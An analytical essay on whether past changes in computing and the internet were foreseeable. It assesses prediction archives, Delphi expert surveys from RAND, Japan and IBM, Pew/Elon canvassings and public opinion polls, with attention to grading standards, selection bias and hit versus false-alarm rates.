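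Few believers gave dates and numbers. In 1992 Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted that the United States would have 100 million users by the end of the decade, and in 1994 he predicted 300 million worldwide. Negroponte guessed a billion by 2000. Common estimates for 2000 are about 400 million, so Cerf was roughly right and Negroponte's guess was more than double the estimated number. Book and Frontani did not grade the predictions, because most were too vague to measure.

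They also tried to classify the speakers as academics, industry experts, engineers or journalists, but gave up because the categories overlapped too much. So their data can't separate the views of the average pundit from those of the average technology employee, which was the question in the 2022 argument. They describe the great majority of speakers as people with a stake in the internet who were not necessarily engineers.

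Elon followed this study with a much larger one. According to Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet*, 65 students helped Janna Anderson in 2003 to find and log more than 4,200 predictions that appeared in public media between 1990 and 1995. Anderson then spent six months checking and cleaning the data. The collection contains none of the 244 earlier statements, so the two can serve as separate samples, although both depend on what reached print. (Elon also began surveying experts directly in 2004, with the Pew Research Center.)

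The 4,200 predictions came from about 1,000 people, an average of about four each. Obviousness here means the share of people who saw a change coming, and counting predictions instead gives more weight to people who made more of them. If 900 cautious people made two predictions each and 100 enthusiasts made 24 each, the enthusiasts would be 10% of the people but would have made 57% of the predictions.

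An older and cruder survey avoided part of this problem. Shortly before the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, a press syndicate asked 74 writers, officials, business leaders and clergymen what American life would be like in the 1990s, according to the magazine American Heritage. The syndicate chose them for their prominence, so they don't represent anyone else. But it asked them all the same question, including any who would never have thought of writing about the subject.

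### Grading predictions

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which fits the story of the handheld computer, whose designers described the device well but misjudged its market. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

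Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, says Wise's study covered 1,556 predictions and reports that people with experience in the relevant field did slightly better. The discrepancy is odd because Armstrong argued that expertise beyond a low minimum hardly helps, and Wise's own summary fits that argument better.

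Counting predictions that are "in the process of fulfilment" also requires the grader to make a forecast. Someone who put a 1930 prediction in this category in 1976 was predicting that the trend would continue.

Predictions about computers seem to have done better than most. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that graders judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. The graders were a panel of eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds, according to Open Philanthropy (2017), an American grant-making organisation. The 80% is a rough figure because it covers only part of one list by two authors, but it is still some of the better evidence that the broad direction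 of computing was foreseeable in the 1960s.

Dan Luu, a programmer who has worked at Google, took forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them for their successes or failures. He graded their predictions for accuracy himself, giving the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, had made predictions too vague to score.

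Kurzweil puts his own accuracy at 86%. According to an article that Luu cites, 115 of his 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were off by only a year or two, which gives 86% if those 12 count as correct. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that the article linked to, so the predictions may differ slightly, but most of the gap between 7% and 86% must come from the grading standard. Luu counted a prediction as right only if it was true as written. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, rated Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", relying on two earlier assessments that graded predictions as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. He compared the true and weakly true predictions with the false and weakly false ones. Luu objects that a weakly true prediction is a false one that the grader has rounded up.

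Both standards are defensible for different purposes. An investor who needs to know whether a product will sell by 2009 should grade as Luu does, while a historian who asks whether Kurzweil grasped the general direction may reasonably give partial credit. But figures from the two standards can't be compared. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reported that Paul Crabtree found about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) to be "at least partly" right, but this doesn't show that Wells was a better forecaster than Dixon.

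The grading standard can change a pundit's score by almost 40 percentage points. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made nine gradable predictions in 2004. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9, or 50%, on a strict reading, but would give him between 7 and 8, or 78% to 89%, with credit for being right about the direction.

Luu argues that the futurists failed mainly because they applied big ideas, above all that exponential growth would continue, to subjects they understood poorly. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year. The real rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it wasn't accelerating. In 1998 Dixon correctly predicted that telephone lines would get cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, although he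 also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

By contrast, Luu thinks highly of internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, in which executives foresaw that the web browser could become a platform more important than any operating system. The executives were writing for colleagues, not the press, so they had less reason to try to impress readers than futurists selling books. But they gave no dates, and Luu concedes that he could have biased the comparison by picking both Microsoft and Yegge from memory because he already thought they had done well. His explanation that accurate forecasters knew their subjects in depth also conflicts with Wise's finding that expertise in the field made no difference. Wise's evidence is older but broader, and Luu hand-picked his few successful forecasters, so his explanation is at most a plausible hypothesis about computing.

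### Lists of famous mistakes

Many people get their idea of past opinion from collections of embarrassing quotations. *Bad Tech Predictions*, a list on a University of Notre Dame website, is typical. It includes economist Paul Krugman's 1998 forecast that the internet would have no more effect on the economy than the fax machine, and Microsoft CEO Steve Ballmer's 2007 prediction that the iPhone had "no chance" of a significant market share.

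The compilers chose these statements because they were wrong, so a list of them would look the same whether 5% or 95% of experts had been wrong. Someone could as easily collect only correct predictions, as Luu accuses futurists of doing. A person who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can quote those 20 despite a 4% success rate.

One wrong forecast is also weak evidence against a forecaster who expressed uncertainty. The journalist David Pogue is on the list for writing in 2006 that Apple would "probably never" bring out a mobile phone. If he meant there was a 20% chance that it would, then even with perfect judgement he would be wrong about one time in five on such forecasts. Pogue also compiled one of the earlier lists that *Bad Tech Predictions* cites as sources.

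This copying from list to list is a further weakness, because the date, occasion and surrounding sentences tend to get lost. Two popular examples are a remark attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM, that there was a world market for about five computers, and one attributed to Ken Olsen of Digital Equipment Corporation, that nobody would want a computer at home. Neither should count as evidence of expert opinion without an original document showing who said it, when, and about what. "A computer in the home" might mean a personal computer, for example, or a machine that controls the heating and lights, and a forecast that is badly wrong about one could be sensible about the other.

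People are also sometimes wrongly credited with correct predictions. Luu describes a popular claim that the designer Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin. In the interview behind it, Fuller imagined an accounting system based on energy, in which wealth could only increase because energy is never destroyed. Bitcoin uses energy but otherwise has almost nothing in common with what he described.

### Hits and false alarms

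Even an honest and complete collection of predictions about the internet would leave out predictions about technologies that flopped. A pundit who predicted the internet's success may have predicted that everything else would succeed too. A pundit's *hit rate* is the share of successes that they predicted would succeed, and their *false-alarm rate* is the share of flops that they predicted would succeed.

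Suppose 20 of 100 new technologies succeed and 80 fail. An enthusiast predicts success for 80% of each group. A more selective pundit predicts success for 60% of those that succeed and 10% of those that fail.

| | Successes predicted to succeed | Flops predicted to succeed | Predictions of success that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Choosier pundit | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 12 of 20 (60%) |

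The choosier pundit's predictions are more informative, although the enthusiast looks better if we count only the successes, of which he foresaw 16 to the other's 12. A technology the enthusiast recommends has a 20% chance of success, the same as before he recommended it. In general, a prediction of success multiplies the odds of success by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the enthusiast this ratio is 80/80 = 1, so his prediction leaves the odds unchanged. For the choosier pundit it is 60/10 = 6, which raises the odds from 20:80 to 120:80, a 60% chance of success.

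If 20 of 100 technologies succeeded, a cynic who dismissed them all would be right 80 times but would still provide 20 examples for lists of bad predictions. His predictions would be as uninformative as those of an enthusiast who endorsed them all, because neither person's opinion varies with the technology.

The Elon collections give something like a hit rate for the internet, since they start from a technology that succeeded, but they contain no matching sample of flops. The gradings by Wise, Albright and Luu start from predictions, so they give the share that came true (the last column of the table). An important change that nobody predicted can't lower anyone's score. To get both rates, a researcher would have to list technologies that people were discussing in, say, 1990, whether or not they later succeeded, and then look for opinions about each. The flops would be easy to find. The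 writer Alvin Toffler predicted in 1970 that people would colonise the oceans well before 2000, and the physicist Gerard O'Neill predicted in the early 1980s that many space colonies would exist by about 2010.

### Diplomats and historians

An archive of American diplomatic cables is close to the complete record needed for this calculation. It holds 1,952,029 messages between the State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979, mostly on routine matters. Decades later, government historians selected 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official documentary history of US foreign policy. A group of social scientists and historians used the two sets to test whether people can recognise historic events as they happen. The philosopher Arthur Danto had argued in 1965 that even an observer with complete knowledge of the present could not, because an event's significance depends on what comes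 after it.

The researchers couldn't ask the diplomats, so they inferred how important each cable had seemed from 22 features, such as its secrecy, its urgency and whether its author had marked it for the president or secretary of state. They chose the features and their weights after reading hundreds of cables. They also trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their contents, and tried both methods on the 1979 cables. The historians had selected 168 of that year's roughly 322,000 cables.

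| | Cables flagged as important | Flagged cables that historians selected | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' markings | 770 | 17 | 10% | 0.23% |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 16% | 0.05% |

A cable the diplomats flagged was about 40 times as likely as an average one to end up in the official history. But 98% of the flagged cables were left out, and 90% of the cables that were included had not been flagged. Historic events are so rare that even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits. In a sample with equal numbers of included and excluded cables, the markings separated the two groups well.

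Some of the misses were things nobody at the time had reason to consider historic. One was an unclassified administrative message from a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Later historians saw it as a moment in the history of gay rights.

The diplomats may have been better judges than these numbers suggest. They marked cables secret to control how they were handled, not to predict which ones historians would select. The historians also had no reason to print every cable on the same negotiation, and 83 of the model's 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as cables they did select. For technology, the result suggests that a pundit who calls an invention historic can have real insight and still usually be wrong.

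### Commentators on their own surprise

Some commentators later wrote about what they had failed to expect. These accounts are retrospective, but hindsight bias usually makes people think they saw things coming, so an admission of surprise at least runs against it. One of the more careful examples is *What has surprised me in computer technology* (Davis, 2022). Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had been telling friends that the language and image models of 2022 would have impressed his younger self without convincing him that human-level AI was close. When they suspected hindsight, he replied with a list of things that had surprised him and still did, including the web, search engines, Wikipedia, smartphones, and the way machine learning from large bodies of text had beaten programs that reason with explicit rules.

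Two of the forecasts have better support than the rest because other people heard them, so in principle someone could check them. Davis says he told his wife in about 1984 that they would not live to see anything like YouTube or Netflix, and she likes to remind him of it. He also recalls "loudly assuring everyone" that the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a program must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, was safe from language models. In May 2019 he got an email about a system that had scored 75%.

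The list can't settle the dispute with his friends, since nobody showed him such a model in 1990. It may also be incomplete. If people stop feeling surprised once they have a good explanation, Davis will mostly remember the surprises he still can't explain, and he does still call the success of learning from text "extremely counterintuitive". He also can't speak for his profession. He writes that he knows of nobody who foresaw how quickly and completely the web would take off. In 1992, Cerf forecast 100 million American internet users. His forecast was about the internet, not the web in particular, but it shows that somebody well known in the field expected very fast growth.

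In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money, and was dismayed at how much they talked about the dangers of AI. He wrote an article for Vox at the time about his fear that speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract them from helping the poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would become hugely important.

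The Vox article records what he published in 2015, while his reasons for doubting are recollections, though still informative. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, so he took their silence as evidence that it didn't. He also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. If many people treat others' silence as evidence, a whole profession can overlook a change because each member is waiting for the others to react.

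Still, it is unclear whether this should have been obvious in 2015. Matthews himself points out that nobody had yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that the case for powerful AI rested largely on abstract reasoning. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists whose similar speculation, he says, went badly wrong.

Matthews's evidence that the other side was right has the opposite selection problem from the famous quotations. He names three people he met at the conference who went on to prominent careers in AI, and says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to. People who left for other fields, or whose confident predictions failed, would be easier to forget. He also now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of AI, so he has some stake in the view he has come to accept.

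## What experts and technology workers expected of computers and the internet

Old articles show only the opinions of people who chose to write them. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing a panel in advance and asking everyone on it the same questions. From the 1960s onwards, several organisations did this for computers, and later for the internet. Many of them used the *Delphi survey*, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. The RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that advised the US military, developed the method so that experts could pool their judgement without meeting. Answers were anonymous, so nobody had to defer to the most eminent expert or defend a position just because they had taken it in public.

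### Four rounds at RAND

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked or consulted for RAND. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 people per panel replied each time.

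The science panel shows how the rounds worked.

1. Panel members listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. This produced 49 items.
2. For each item, they gave the probability that it would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person thought it had a 50% chance of having arrived. They then took the median of these years (the middle answer) and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers.
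3. Where the panel roughly agreed, they announced the consensus and invited objections. For 17 of the other items, they asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it.
4. They passed on the minority's reasons for the items still in dispute and asked for dates again.

Answers could change by decades. The panel's median date for the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer didn't attribute such shifts to better arguments, because they had also reworded some questions and some panel members had dropped out or joined. Across the panels, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size, which shows growing agreement but not necessarily greater accuracy.

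Few later surveys measure obviousness as directly as this one. Half the automation panel gave computer tracking of all air traffic at least a 50% chance of arriving by 1974 (the median date), and three-quarters gave it that chance by 1977 (the upper quartile). The obviousness of "by 1977" was therefore 75% at a threshold of 50%, but it would have been much lower with a stricter threshold. When Gordon and Helmer asked for the year by which people felt 90% sure, it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year, so an event given an even chance of happening within 20 years was given a 90% chance only within 36 years.

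### What the automation panel expected

The table gives some of the automation panel's forecasts. Gordon and Helmer listed the items in order of their median dates, and where the table shows a range, it is based on the item's place in that list.

| Development | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computer tracking of all air traffic | 1974 | Roughly on time |
| Direct links from shops to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–79 | Came, but mostly later |
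| Machine translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Decades late |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by management | 1979 | Too vague to grade |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | Decades late |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Not by 2010 |
| Newspapers printed out in the home | 1990–2010 | Overtaken by the web |

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Asking the wrong questions*, also counts automated subway trains and computerised tax collection among the successes. He was most struck that the panel expected household robots and machine translation decades before a device that delivered a newspaper to the home, which turned out to be much easier. He also points out that the list omits general-purpose computing, the internet and mobile phones.

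Evans's criticism is slightly unfair to RAND's experts as a whole, because he doesn't discuss the science panel's list. That panel expected a central data store with wide public access, and its median date fell between 1975 and 1983. But a central store is closer to an electronic library than to the internet, so Evans's main point stands. The experts imagined a separate machine for each job and did not foresee that one kind of machine, running different software, would do nearly all of them.

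They also misjudged the effect on jobs. Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The panel's median forecast was that office automation would displace a quarter of the workforce by the second half of the 1970s, but American clerical employment kept growing through that decade.

Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their study's questions were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for a single date for changes that were bound to be gradual. They also wrote that such a study could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs. That limitation matters here because a panel can only give dates for things that somebody has thought of.

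### Japan's forty-year record

Japan has repeated the exercise about every five years since 1971, on a much larger scale. The first survey covered 644 possible developments and drew 2,482 responses, and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149 and drew 2,385. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the official check on the first five surveys, in which twelve expert panels judged that about 70% of the developments had been fully or partly realised.

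The success rate falls sharply if partly realised topics are excluded. According to *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), graders who assessed the first survey's topics in 1989 found 28% fully realised and another 36% partially. About twenty years after the fifth survey, 10% of its topics were fully realised and 58% partially, so its success rate was either a tenth or about two-thirds, depending on whether partial realisation counts.

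None of these figures measures pace. Yokoo explains that the panels didn't compare the predicted and actual years because it was often hard to say when something had been realised, so a forecast for 1987 that came true in 2005 still counts as a success.

Even so, the surveys contain some impressive forecasts about networks. In 1971 the experts expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980 and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1987 they expected a nationwide system for exchanging second-hand goods by 1994. These are recognisably things that people now do on the internet, though nobody used that word. A high share of the topics in information and communication technology were fully realised, which agrees with Albright's finding that forecasts about computers did better than most.

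Forecasts about communications often failed because another technology took the place of the one the experts expected. The 1992 panel, for example, expected an international ISDN network, a digital version of the telephone system, to reach almost every country by 2004, but another technology replaced it. Yokoo reports that such replacement was a more common reason for failure in communications and electronics than in other fields. She also mentions that some topics the experts had considered unimportant came true, notably in computing and communications, so they could predict a development correctly without seeing why it would matter.

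Repeating the questionnaire had modest effects in a more recent Japanese survey. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that about a fifth of predicted dates shifted later by two or three years, while the range of answers narrowed by five years for around half the topics. A narrow range can hide a minority that turns out to be right. Shortly before Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in February 1997, Japanese experts had predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015.

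### The right services on the wrong network

In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Silicon Valley think tank, published a report on teletext and videotex for the US National Science Foundation. Teletext sent pages of text to a television screen, and videotex also let the viewer reply, usually over a telephone line or a cable. According to a New York Times article reprinted in part by Poynter (2011), the report said that by the end of the century such systems might change society as profoundly as the car and commercial television had.

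Neither technology caught on in the United States, but the Pew Research Center found in 2014 that many of the report's other predictions had come true on the internet. The institute's researchers had expected people to use home systems for messages, shopping and finding information. They also expected more work at home outside fixed hours, news tailored to each reader's interests, music on demand, fewer bank branches, and information about residents flowing out of their homes. They were about right on the rate of adoption too. They wrote that by 1998 the service might not be in every home but would probably be in a neighbour's, and about a quarter of Americans were online that year.

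At the time of the report, ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, linked fewer than 300 computers. The report is therefore good evidence that many social effects of home networks were foreseeable in 1982, even to people who expected the wrong network to succeed. It also counts against a general rule that a technology's effects are harder to predict than the technology itself, as Wise found for earlier decades.

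Its political forecasts were less accurate. The researchers described routine electronic referendums and wrote that videotex "might mean the end of the two-party system", as voters banded together behind hundreds of slates of candidates. They were more perceptive about risks to individuals, warning, according to Education Week (1982), that privacy, equal access and consumer protection would become more important as the systems spread.

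A single team did this work, so it doesn't show how many experts agreed. Pew's writer also chose the examples thirty years later, and the team often hedged with words like "might".

### Who answered in 2004

The Pew Research Center and Elon University began asking larger numbers of experts about the internet in September 2004. For *The Future of the Internet*, Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) e-mailed a list of respected technology experts and social analysts, asked them to pass the invitation on to colleagues and friends, and received 1,286 responses. About half the respondents had been online before 1993, roughly a third worked at universities, and another third worked for companies or consultancies. This was a canvassing, so the results describe only those who replied.

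The respondents could agree or disagree with each forecast or challenge its wording. Some left it blank.

| Forecast for 2014 | Agreed | Disagreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one devastating attack on information networks or the US power grid | 66% | 11% | Depends on the meaning of "devastating" |
| Most students spend part of their school days in virtual classes | 57% | 18% | Wrong |
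| 90% of Americans go online from home over much faster connections | 52% | 20% | Wrong |
| Groups of political, religious and violent zealots solidify and grow | 48% | 22% | Plausible but hard to measure |
| Most people filter out opposing political views online, which polarises debate | 32% | 37% | Partly right, hard to grade |
| Security concerns are solved and over half of American votes are cast online | 32% | 35% | Wrong |

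The broadband forecast is the easiest to grade because it contains a number. Connecticut Public (2014) reported a Pew survey in which 87% of American adults used the internet at all in early 2014, so 90% of Americans can't have been using fast connections at home. Still, those who agreed with the forecast were broadly right that almost the whole country would be online.

The last two rows are more troubling because the level of agreement didn't distinguish the better forecast from the worse one. The same share of respondents expected people to shut out opposing political views as expected most Americans to vote online, but the first forecast looks at least partly right in hindsight and the second was plainly wrong. The percentages also depend on whether they include people who neither agreed nor disagreed. Of everyone in the canvassing, 32% agreed with the forecast about political filtering,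 but among those who either agreed or disagreed the figure was 32/(32 + 37) = 46%.

Fox and colleagues also asked how much the internet would change various institutions by 2014, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 10 (radical change). News and publishing had the highest average rating, 8.46, and religion had the lowest, 4.69. The high rating for news and publishing looks right, although ratings like these can't be checked against a measured outcome.

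Many respondents admitted surprise when they looked back on the previous ten years. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, one wrote, "E-mail was expected. The Web took us completely by surprise." Another still had slides from a 1992 talk, given when he or she wasn't sure that the web would beat rival systems such as Gopher. Several were disappointed that schools had changed so slowly, but a majority of the group forecast that most students would be attending virtual classes within ten years.

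### Forecasts for 2020

Pew and Elon went on to run a long series of these canvassings. Four of them, between 2005 and 2011, asked about life in 2020. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) looked back at eight of the topics in *Predicting the Internet*. Each canvassing had a different group of respondents, so changes from one to the next don't show that people changed their minds.

The largest majority, 81% in 2009–10, chose the statement that by 2020 the internet would have enhanced human intelligence, and that people with access to more information would become smarter and make better choices. Only 16% chose the opposite statement, that the internet would not have enhanced intelligence and might even be lowering the IQs of heavy users. Both statements mentioned Nicholas Carr, a technology writer who had recently argued in The Atlantic that Google might be making people stupid, so some respondents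 may have been giving their opinion of his article.

This forecast is nearly impossible to grade. Vogels and colleagues point out that intelligence has no standard definition. They cite a 2019 review that found signs of harm to attention, as Carr had feared, but also some support for the view that the internet helps people go beyond what they have learned. It is even harder to measure whether people "make better choices." A more useful question would have named a test and a group of people to take it.

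The next largest majority, 72%, expected the internet to make governments, businesses, charities and other mainstream institutions significantly more efficient and responsive. Vogels and colleagues date this canvassing to 2005–06 in their summary but to 2009–10 in their list of topics. The later date must be right, because Zona-M's *An Internet Report from ten years ago* (2020) describes a 2010 Pew report on the same question. Vogels and colleagues thought that by 2020 customers and citizens had mixed feelings about how responsive organisations were. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who had taken part, was surprised at how slowly the change had happened and thought it needed another ten years. The majority may have been right about the direction of change and too optimistic about its pace, but the forecast covered too many institutions for anyone to be confident of this.

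In 2005–06, 56% of respondents agreed that by 2020 a worldwide network would give mobile communications to anyone, anywhere, at extremely low cost. The forecast was wrong as written, because billions of people were still not using the internet in 2020 and many of them couldn't afford it. It was right in a looser sense, because mobile phones had spread to most of the world and become many people's main way of getting online.

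In 2007–08, 56% of respondents rejected the statement that tolerance would have advanced significantly by 2020, due in great part to the internet, with less violence, less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes. Later evidence supported this majority. Vogels and colleagues cite the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremism and counted over 1,000 active hate groups in the United States in early 2019, and research showing that YouTube led people towards more extreme political videos. But one of the sceptics, the digital strategist Christine Boese, pointed out in 2020 that gay people had won much wider acceptance over the same period. Because tolerance rose for some groups and fell for others, the forecast can't be graded as simply right or wrong.

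The remaining forecasts for which Vogels and colleagues give percentages have similar problems. In 2011, 57% correctly doubted that English would be so indispensable online that it would displace other languages, while 51% expected technology firms to protect users from government interference, which only some did. In 2007–08, 56% agreed that few lines would divide work from personal time "and that's OK", but the question had no good answer for people who expected the lines to blur and disliked the idea.

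### Agreement is not a probability

Most of these statements combine several claims. The one about tolerance had three: tolerance would rise significantly, the internet would be a major cause, and violence and hate crimes would fall. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance and considered them independent would give the whole statement a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and ought to disagree with it, even though she thought each part was likely. The 56% who disagreed may therefore include optimists as well as people who foresaw the hostility of the 2010s. Respondents could also be right much more easily by rejecting such a statement than by accepting it, since one false part makes the whole statement false.

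The percentage who agree with a statement also doesn't show how confident people are. If respondents agree whenever they give a statement at least a 50% chance, then 81% agreement is consistent with an average probability anywhere from about 40% (the 81% all say 50% and the rest say 0%) to about 90% (the 81% are certain and the rest are just below 50%). If respondents did use "agree" that way, the percentages can serve as rough estimates of obviousness at a threshold of 50%, but they can't be used to calculate a Brier score.

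The respondents also chose to take part, and many were probably more enthusiastic about the internet than their colleagues. That enthusiasm may help explain the 81%, but nobody can measure how much.

### Access, emotion and politics

Vogels and colleagues interviewed some of the original participants in late 2020. The futurist Jamais Cascio, who had argued against Carr in 2009, said that mobility, bandwidth and video had developed much as the trends of the time suggested. He said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He and other futurists had thought of the internet as a technology for finding information, but he now thought it was mainly for interacting with people. He believed the clues had been there, because communication tools such as chat programs had been popular since before the web.

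Boese had foreseen more. Her 1998 dissertation described how online groups retreat among like-minded people and come back with more extreme positions, and in 2007–08 she predicted greater polarisation. Both statements were recorded at the time. Yet what followed "GREATLY surprised" her, because she hadn't expected people to live in separate realities offline as well. She also noted that algorithms that choose what each person sees were not yet a powerful social force when she made her forecast.

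These interviews and the canvassings suggest that experts foresaw the spread of access better than its effects on emotion and politics. The contrast is partly due to measurement. Access can be counted, so a forecast of 90% that misses still looks close, but there is no similar way to tell how close a forecast about anger or trust came. Vogels and colleagues also chose several interviewees because they had been right, so the interviews are not a fair sample of the respondents. Experts did anticipate some political effects. A third of the 2004 group expected political filtering, and by 2007–08 a majority doubted that the internet would make people more tolerant.

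Concern became common later, after the effects had begun to show. The Benton Institute describes a canvassing of 979 experts in the summer of 2019, in which many said that digital disruption would hurt democracy.

### Looking for ordinary technology workers

All these respondents were experts of some kind, but the 2022 argument about smartphones also concerned the average employee of a technology company. An IBM study comes closer to covering such employees. *Study of Advanced Applications* (Wylie, 1971) reports a Delphi survey of IBM staff and of people at organisations belonging to GUIDE, an association of IBM's customers. Over four questionnaires, they forecast how people would use computers by 1985. The full report was confidential, so IBM had less reason to use it for publicity.

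The panel expected a little over 1% of homes to have a terminal by 1985, with a screen and keyboard connected by cable television lines to a large computer elsewhere. People would use it for banking, shopping, news, lessons and office work. By 1984, 8.2% of American households had a computer, so the forecast seems too cautious, although most of those computers stood alone. Like the videotex report, the panel described the services well but did not foresee the personal computer.

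They forecast office technology well, expecting electronic mail and terminals for editing and proofreading text. They were far too optimistic about factories. They thought that by 1985 factories would use robots with human abilities to sense and handle objects, and that computers would be capable of creative engineering design. They also expected a "Cashless/Checkless Society" in 20% of metropolitan areas. Wylie's instructions may have encouraged this optimism, because the study was about what users would want "independent of technological constraints".

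This panel was also unrepresentative of computing staff, because the organisers chose people for their reputation, experience, responsible positions and interest in the future of data processing. The same problem affects a survey of IEEE Fellows that Marina Gorbis and David Pescovitz carried out in about 2006, since the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, elects Fellows for distinguished work. The people from companies in the 2004 canvassing had also either been on a list of respected experts or known someone who was.

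None of these surveys used a probability sample of technology workers, so they don't directly show what the average employee expected. The IBM study does show that some senior people in the industry were discussing home banking and shopping by computer in 1970, but it is unknown whether the people who worked for them believed any of it.

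## What the public expected of computers and the internet

Many opinion polls come closer to a probability sample than the expert panels did, because pollsters dial telephone numbers at random. However, pollsters often asked *attitude questions*, about whether a technology was good or frightening, or asked people what they would like to buy. Only *forecast questions*, which ask what respondents expect to happen, give direct evidence of how obvious a change was, because whether people want or fear a change does not show whether they expect it.

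### Rockets to the moon

One of the oldest forecast questions is also one of the better ones, because it named a recognisable event and a deadline. In 1949 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether "men in rockets will be able to reach the moon" within 50 years. Only 15% said yes, according to a CNN article on the website of KEYT, a Californian television station. About five years later the figure was 38%. Astronauts landed on the moon in 1969, 30 years before the deadline. If people said yes whenever they thought the event more likely than not, the obviousness of a moon landing by 1999 was about 15% in 1949.

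In 1957, the year of the first satellite, Gallup asked Americans when they expected a moon landing. Gallup reports the public's estimate as 20 years, and it took 12. According to the CNN article, around 40% expected a landing within about 25 years, while 14% gave answers that the pollsters filed under "never, silly". The two summaries are consistent if 20 years was the typical answer among people who named a date. In December 1959, 44% thought the Soviet Union would get there first and 35% the United States, according to the Marist Poll. The public at first underestimated the pace of spaceflight, but its expectations moved in the right direction as rockets improved.

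### Computers in the home

Early polls on computers mostly measured attitudes. In a survey published by the Government of Canada (1972), 47% agreed that computers would mean a higher standard of living. In the same report, 70% felt that computers would cause unemployment or could make serious errors by ignoring human factors, a figure that combines a forecast with a complaint. Around 1980, the pollster Louis Harris asked Americans two questions that didn't require a view about the future. He found that 60% thought computers had improved the quality of life and slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*.

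In December 1982, the firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White telephoned 1,019 registered voters for Time's *The Computer Moves In*. Nearly 80% expected home computers to become as commonplace as "television sets or dishwashers" in the fairly near future. The accuracy of that forecast depends on the appliance, because almost every American home had a television but fewer than half had a dishwasher. Computers had reached half of households by 2000 but were still short of the television's level in 2015. The forecast's accuracy also depends on whether "fairly near" meant 1985 or 2000, and it could mean either.

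Even so, this poll offers the best support of any of these polls for the rejoinder in the 2022 argument that the spread of computers surprised nobody who was paying attention. When fewer than one home in ten had a computer, most voters seem to have expected computers to become ordinary household goods. They didn't say that computers would outnumber people, and the poll doesn't show how soon they expected computers to become common.

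Harris asked a more precise question in September 1983, in a poll of 1,256 adults sponsored by a telephone company. He presented the poll at a Smithsonian symposium called "The Road After 1984". According to a news agency report in The Michigan Daily, *Big Brother is here, poll says* (1983), 10% of respondents owned a computer and 50% expected to own one within five years. In 1989, the Census Bureau found that 15.0% of households had a computer.

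A yes to Harris's question might mean only "more likely than not", so realistic answers did not require exactly 50% to buy a computer. If the half who said yes each had a 50% chance of buying one, and everyone else had no chance, 25% would have ended up with a computer. The true figure was well below that, although the census counted households and Harris counted people. Respondents who foresaw the direction of change were badly wrong about its pace, at least in their own homes.

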